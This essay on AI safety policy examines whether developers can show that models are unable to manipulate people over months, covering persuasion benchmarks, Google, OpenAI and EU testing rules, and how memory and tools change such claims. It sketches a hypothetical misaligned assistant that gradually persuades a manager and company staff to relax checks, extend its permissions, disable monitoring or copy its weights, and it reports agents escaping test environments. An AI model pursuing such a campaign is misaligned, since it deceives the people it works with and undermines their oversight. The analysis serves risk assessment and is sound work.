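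*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, measured models' willingness to persuade. The researchers instructed each model to persuade a user of positions ranging from the harmless to support for terrorism, and counted how often it tried. On clearly harmful topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. Gemini 3 Pro tried in almost every case, compared with 35 per cent for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

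These figures do not show that Gemini 3 Pro is good at persuasion and the other two are bad at it. GPT-5.1 had the highest average score of the ten models in Ψ-Bench, where the requests were much less objectionable. Gemini attempted harmful persuasion about 90 per cent of the time when set to reason briefly, but only about 25 per cent when set to reason at length. More reasoning is unlikely to have made it that much worse at writing persuasive messages, so it was probably less willing to write them.

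A model's willingness to persuade also depends on the subject. When Kowal and colleagues asked for persuasion in favour of conspiracy theories or undermining human control, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20 per cent of the time. A request to weaken an approval rule for small software changes sounds far more ordinary, so a developer shouldn't expect a model that refuses extreme topics to refuse this request too.

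Tests by Dementaviciute and colleagues show how refusals can make capable models look weak. In one test, a model has to write a paragraph that convinces another model of a false statement. GPT-5.6 Sol instead corrected the statement in 64 per cent of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. When it did argue for the false statement, it succeeded 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model. It may have chosen to argue for the easier statements, so 91 per cent could exaggerate its ability, but its low overall score clearly understated that ability.

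Claude Fable 5.1 shows the same contrast, ranking in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. One of those three tests whether a model can get its partner to say a secret word without noticing, and Claude refused to play. When Dementaviciute and colleagues excluded refusals and empty replies instead of scoring them as zero, the average correlation between the tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Their method missed indirect refusals, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's corrections.

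Refusals are still valuable protection against a fraudster who needs a model to write to his victims. They protect less against a misaligned model, because nobody asks it to manipulate anyone. The office assistant receives only ordinary requests for summaries, memos and lists, so it has nothing to refuse. If its training had given it a lasting aversion to manipulation, that would be a reason to trust it, but it wouldn't show that the assistant was unable to manipulate people. Dassanayake and colleagues think current evidence is too weak to justify such trust in highly capable models.

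### What Google tests

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, September 2025) announced Google's threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold's wording could cover months of contact, but Google's test for it is much shorter.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with 610 people, using much the same design as in its studies described earlier. Participants either had one conversation with a model instructed to persuade them or read information cards. None of them came back for a second session.

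The models were more effective than the cards on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind reports that the results were not close to the level that would trigger a closer review and that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. It doesn't say how large an effect would have been enough.

Kowal and colleagues object that the study was too small to be very reassuring. The average odds of a change in belief roughly doubled between the two Gemini models, but the margins of error were so wide that the difference was not statistically significant. A rough calculation supports their objection. If the 421 people who talked to a model were split evenly between the two, the study would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 43 per cent in the share who changed their minds, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller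 rise.

A developer who wants to argue that a model is unable to steer people over time has to show that the model's effect is small. Failing to detect a difference between two models doesn't show this, especially when both are more persuasive than the cards.

Google also classifies manipulation as misuse, so a model that reaches the threshold needs additional deployment safeguards before external release, but not before the company's own staff use it. Dassanayake and colleagues worry mainly about models inside AI companies. Google's separate level for stealth and situational awareness, revised in April 2026, does cover high-risk internal use, but a model that manipulated staff well and did badly on tests like the customer-support challenge might not reach that level.

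King lists Google's next steps as tests with higher stakes, with audio, images and video, and with models that can act as agents. She does not mention tests that involve repeated sessions with the same people. Outsiders also have little power to demand such tests, since the assessment *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

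### Other developers and the EU

OpenAI used to test its models for persuasion before releasing them. In one test, which Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted, a model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another model in a single conversation. In April 2025, the company decided to stop assessing models for persuasion before release, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. OpenAI's later governance framework lists harmful manipulation as a risk again. Without a test of persuasion before release, the company has no direct evidence that a new model is unable to manipulate people, in one session or in many.

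Anthropic (2025) argues in a pilot risk report that its models from the summer of 2025 did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. The evaluations in the report's appendices include tests of secret sabotage, deliberate underperformance in research and strategies for subverting oversight. These could be relevant to the planning and concealment in a long manipulation campaign, but none of them measures whether a model can change what a person does over several sessions.

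Other developers have begun to assess the risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) treats harmful manipulation as one of three dangerous capabilities, alongside cyber attacks and help with biological and other weapons.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. According to Dementaviciute and colleagues, providers of the most capable models commit to assessing it. Whether this leads to tests of sustained manipulation depends on what regulators accept as an assessment. To cover the office campaign, a rule would have to require that the same people return for several sessions and that the model can use what it learned from them earlier. Requiring "multi-turn" tests would not be enough, because several exchanges in a single chat already count as multi-turn. Google's study was multi-turn in this sense, although each participant talked to the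 model only once.

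## How does the answer change with the way a model is deployed?

A model's **deployment configuration** consists of the settings around it, such as memory, tools, who can start a conversation and whom the model can contact. These settings differ between products, so a claim that the model cannot do something may be true in one product and false in another.

### One model in four products

Suppose a misaligned model aims to get the approval rule relaxed, and the manager could encounter it in any of four products. The first is a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations. The second is an assistant that has memory but answers only when she writes. The third is a companion app on her phone that remembers her and can message her first. The fourth is a workplace agent, run by her company, with access to email, shared documents and many of her colleagues.

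In the table, "yes" means that the product supplies what the model would need, not that the model would use it well.

| | Chat without memory | Assistant with memory | Companion app that can write first | Workplace agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, including email and documents |
| User model | Only within one chat | Yes, from what she tells it | Yes, mostly about her private life | Yes, from her work and her colleagues' messages |
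| Relationship | Partly, since people can grow attached to a model that forgets them | Yes | Yes, as the purpose of the product | Yes, through useful work |
| Strategy consistency | No place to keep a plan | Partly, in notes about her | Partly, in notes about her | Yes, in task files and documents |
| Repeated access | Only when she returns | Only when she returns | Yes, but only to her | Yes, to her and her colleagues |
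| Strongest inability claim | It can't build on earlier chats | It can't pursue someone who stops using it, or approach anyone else | It can't approach anyone else, or see or change anything outside the chat | None from the configuration alone |

If each chat starts blank, the model can't carry out a long campaign, but it might still win the manager over in one conversation.

The assistant with memory could run most of the campaign if its user keeps using it, and she will if she needs it for her job. But it can influence the head of security only through her.

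The companion app can choose its timing, but it knows about the office only from what she tells it in the evening. It could encourage her to stand up to the auditors and never find out whether she did. The WhatsApp agent was set up in roughly this way, and nearly half of the participants did what it asked, so the app's isolation should not reassure a developer much.

The workplace agent has all the tools the campaign requires. To claim that it can't steer the manager, the developer would have to show that the model lacks a necessary skill even with them.

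### Claims about a model and claims about a system

A claim about a model concerns what its weights make possible, so it should hold in every realistic product, while a claim about a system covers only one model in one configuration. If a workplace agent steers a manager for six weeks, then it is false that its model can't do this, but the same model in a blank chat may still be unable to.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates a model's capability from the system it runs in when it lists reasons why a misaligned model might not cause severe harm. One reason is that the model can't carry out the task autonomously. Another, which it calls "system architecture", is that the model has no suitable outputs or lacks "mechanisms to persist sufficiently to execute the harm". Memory is one such mechanism.

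Turning memory off therefore supports a claim only about the system, and even that claim can fail in several ways. For example, the manager may paste last week's chat into a new one to avoid explaining everything again. The new chat then contains the earlier conversation, including any suggestion the assistant made to return to the subject after the audit.

Outside developers can also add memory when they use a model through its API. Gressel and colleagues did this for the WhatsApp agent, so turning off memory in Anthropic's app would not have affected them. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can configure the model, so only claims about the model itself are still useful.

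A model may also be able to read files it wrote earlier. In the office, the assistant could tell from its old daily lists when the manager began to approve everything without comment. A setting labelled "memory" might not control access to a shared folder.

The developer could make the more precise claim that no text from an earlier session reaches the model by any route. A tester could check this by mentioning an invented detail in one session, such as a dog's name, and trying to get the model to produce it in later ones. This would find leaks through files, search and connected apps if the tester thought to try them, but users could still paste in text from earlier sessions.

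### How a claim lapses while the model stays the same

Suppose a developer establishes in January that its assistant can't build on earlier chats. In March the developer adds memory. In April it raises the limit on chat length, so a conversation that used to run out of room after two days can continue for a month. In May it allows the assistant to send reminders, and in June it adds access to email. By July the January claim is false, even though the model hasn't changed.

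Each of these changes looks small. One team may conclude that memory is harmless and another that reminders are harmless, without either considering an assistant that has both, which remembers the audit and writes to the manager on the afternoon it ends. Four features that can each be on or off give 16 configurations. A month-long trial of all 16, with the 274 people per group that the photograph trial needed, would require about 4,400 people to complete it.

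Testing the assistant with every feature switched on would take less work. If it can't steer people then, it probably can't with fewer features. This assumes that features only help a manipulator, which is usually true, but in the tests with simulated clients, a profile of the wrong person made everyday requests less successful. An assistant with outdated notes could therefore do worse than one with none.

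Real products change in similar ways. A finding in March 2025 that ChatGPT forgot passing remarks would no longer have held in April, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's background summaries.

The second example isolates the effect of deployment less well, because the model changed too. In August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while ChatGPT Work and the coding product Codex kept the July versions. A claim about "GPT-5.6 Sol" could refer to either of two models. Subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans also got a slider for how much effort ChatGPT puts into a response. That setting alone might affect whether a safety claim holds, since a similar setting changed how often Gemini 3 Pro attempted harmful persuasion.

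### When do companies have to test again?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to "significant new features" that make an earlier assessment no longer reasonably applicable. But it covers only biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI that improves itself, and explicitly leaves out persuasion. The framework would therefore not have required a manipulation test for ChatGPT's April 2025 memory feature, however much the feature helped ChatGPT influence people. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version, so the rules may change.

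In its newer Frontier Governance Framework, which covers manipulation, OpenAI says it will update its risk report if integrating a model into its products materially increases risk, and may run lighter tests when it has reason to think the risk has changed. But it also believes that monitoring after release may be a better response to manipulation than testing before release. If OpenAI doesn't test a model for manipulation before release, it will have no test to repeat when it adds a feature.

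The EU's written rules are stricter. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, applies to models, not the systems built on them, but it tells developers to consider the software into which others may foreseeably integrate a model. Developers must also state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold. A developer whose justification depends on the absence of memory should therefore list adding memory as one of those conditions.

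If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update its report to the EU's AI Office. It must also do so if additional tools, new integrations or more computing power per answer make a material difference. For its most capable models, the developer must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed.

The deadline for the risk assessment depends on how the change is classified. A developer that deliberately changes a model must complete a full assessment before making the change available. If something else triggers the assessment, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the trigger. Under the Code, the same model with access to different tools counts as different versions, so adding a memory tool could reasonably count as changing the model. But a developer might describe memory as part of the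 app and launch it before completing the assessment.

Tests must also match expected use, including the tools in products the developer plans or is considering. A company that intends to launch a memory feature in spring can't rely on a winter test without it. But a tester might argue that testing an assistant with an empty memory meets this requirement, and such a test would show little about what the assistant could do after six months with the manager.

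The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the legal duties apply to new models from August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from August 2026. The ChatGPT memory change came before both dates.

### Inside the company that develops the model

A developer's own staff may be the most valuable people for a misaligned model to influence. Dassanayake and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced models internally before they release them. An employee might be able to extend the model's permissions, switch off its monitoring or copy its weights to an outside server. The model could also influence which safety research the company pursues.

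The same few people may work with the model every day for months. An engineer who has ten exchanges with it each working day will have about 1,300 in half a year. The office campaign needed thirty contacts, so the model could use about one exchange in forty for manipulation and do honest work in the rest. The engineer would also have worked with it on past projects, and might trust it with more because of its good record.

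Dassanayake and colleagues point to other features of AI companies that would help a manipulator. The work is so technical that an employee may be unable to check the model's explanation. The model could also cite competition as a reason not to delay. It might argue that it deserves moral consideration and that its restrictions are therefore wrong, and an employee who believed this could help it in good faith. If it gradually persuaded a whole team that safety checks were a nuisance, that would be harder to reverse than a software flaw.

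Models that an AI company deploys internally can have very broad access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's safety practices, notes that employees can let such models use Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. This case resembles that of the workplace agent, except that the rule the model pushes people to relax may be one that restrains the model itself.

Pre-release testing can come too late for a developer's own employees, who may have worked with the model for months by then. The European Commission's Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market at the latest. It also requires lighter tests throughout development, but the developer chooses when to run them. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. A model persuading an employee to relax a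 check should count as such a case.

OpenAI now reviews a model's safety before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. Internal use can itself reveal problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a few employees tried a model trained for long-running tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, and the company paused access.

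A long campaign is harder in such a company, partly because colleagues talk about the model constantly, and two of them may notice that it gave them different reasons for the same request. The company also keeps logs and can sometimes read the model's reasoning as well as its replies. Its employees also know better than most people that a model might be misaligned.

These protections are weaker than they look if the model has been useful to everyone. Colleagues who compare notes may reassure one another, and Dassanayake et al. describe an informal network of advocates who all believe they are advancing safety. The logs would mostly contain good work, so an investigator would have to connect requests made weeks apart to detect manipulation.

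Replacing models frequently also limits a campaign, because a new model may not share the old one's aim. In August 2026, for example, the new versions of GPT-5.6 replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, which would have interrupted any campaign by the older model. But Codex and ChatGPT Work kept their July models, and a new model could have access to the old one's notes. Replacement protects a company most if the new model has a different aim and starts without the old one's files, though working without those files would be less convenient for the staff.

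### Should limits on the product carry more of the safety case?

A developer could reply that it doesn't need to prove that a model lacks a skill if the deployment limits what the model can do. An engineer can check in an afternoon whether an assistant has permission to send email, whereas showing directly that it succeeds in manipulating people less than 0.1 per cent of the time would take a test with about 4,600 people. Such limits also remain useful as models improve, because a more intelligent model may well gain a planning skill that its predecessor lacked, but it still can't recall a conversation that no longer exists.

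This argument is strong when applied to the blank chat and reasonable for the assistant with memory. It is weaker for the workplace agent, because the agent needs its memory, email and contacts to do its job, even though they would also help it manipulate people, and removing them would reduce it to a blank chat.

Checking that a limit exists is also easier than checking that it works. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI believes the incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone for highly capable models. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in the network's settings to get limited internet access, and IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Both incidents were technical failures, not manipulation, but they show that a limit can fail in ways its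 designers did not foresee.

Manipulation adds a difficulty, because the person being manipulated may be able to change the assistant's settings. If the manager can switch on memory or connect her email, the assistant can suggest that she do so to save time. The suggestion would be ordinary and helpful, and she might be right to accept it. But a limit she can remove protects her only as far as she can resist the assistant, and the developer was trying not to rely on that resistance.

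Much of the safety case can therefore rest on limits if someone who doesn't work with the assistant controls them, and if the safety claim lapses whenever they change. A company could choose limits that leave the agent useful, such as letting it remember projects but not personal remarks, or deleting its notes about people every month. Deletion would not undo concessions such as the daily list, so somebody would have to review those separately.

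When an AI company uses a model internally, the most valuable limit may be on who decides the model's permissions rather than on the software. If the employees who decide never work with the model, its months of good work with the engineers will give it much less influence over the decision. The engineers could still argue on its behalf, so those employees would need to examine the evidence themselves rather than rely only on the engineers' confidence in the model.
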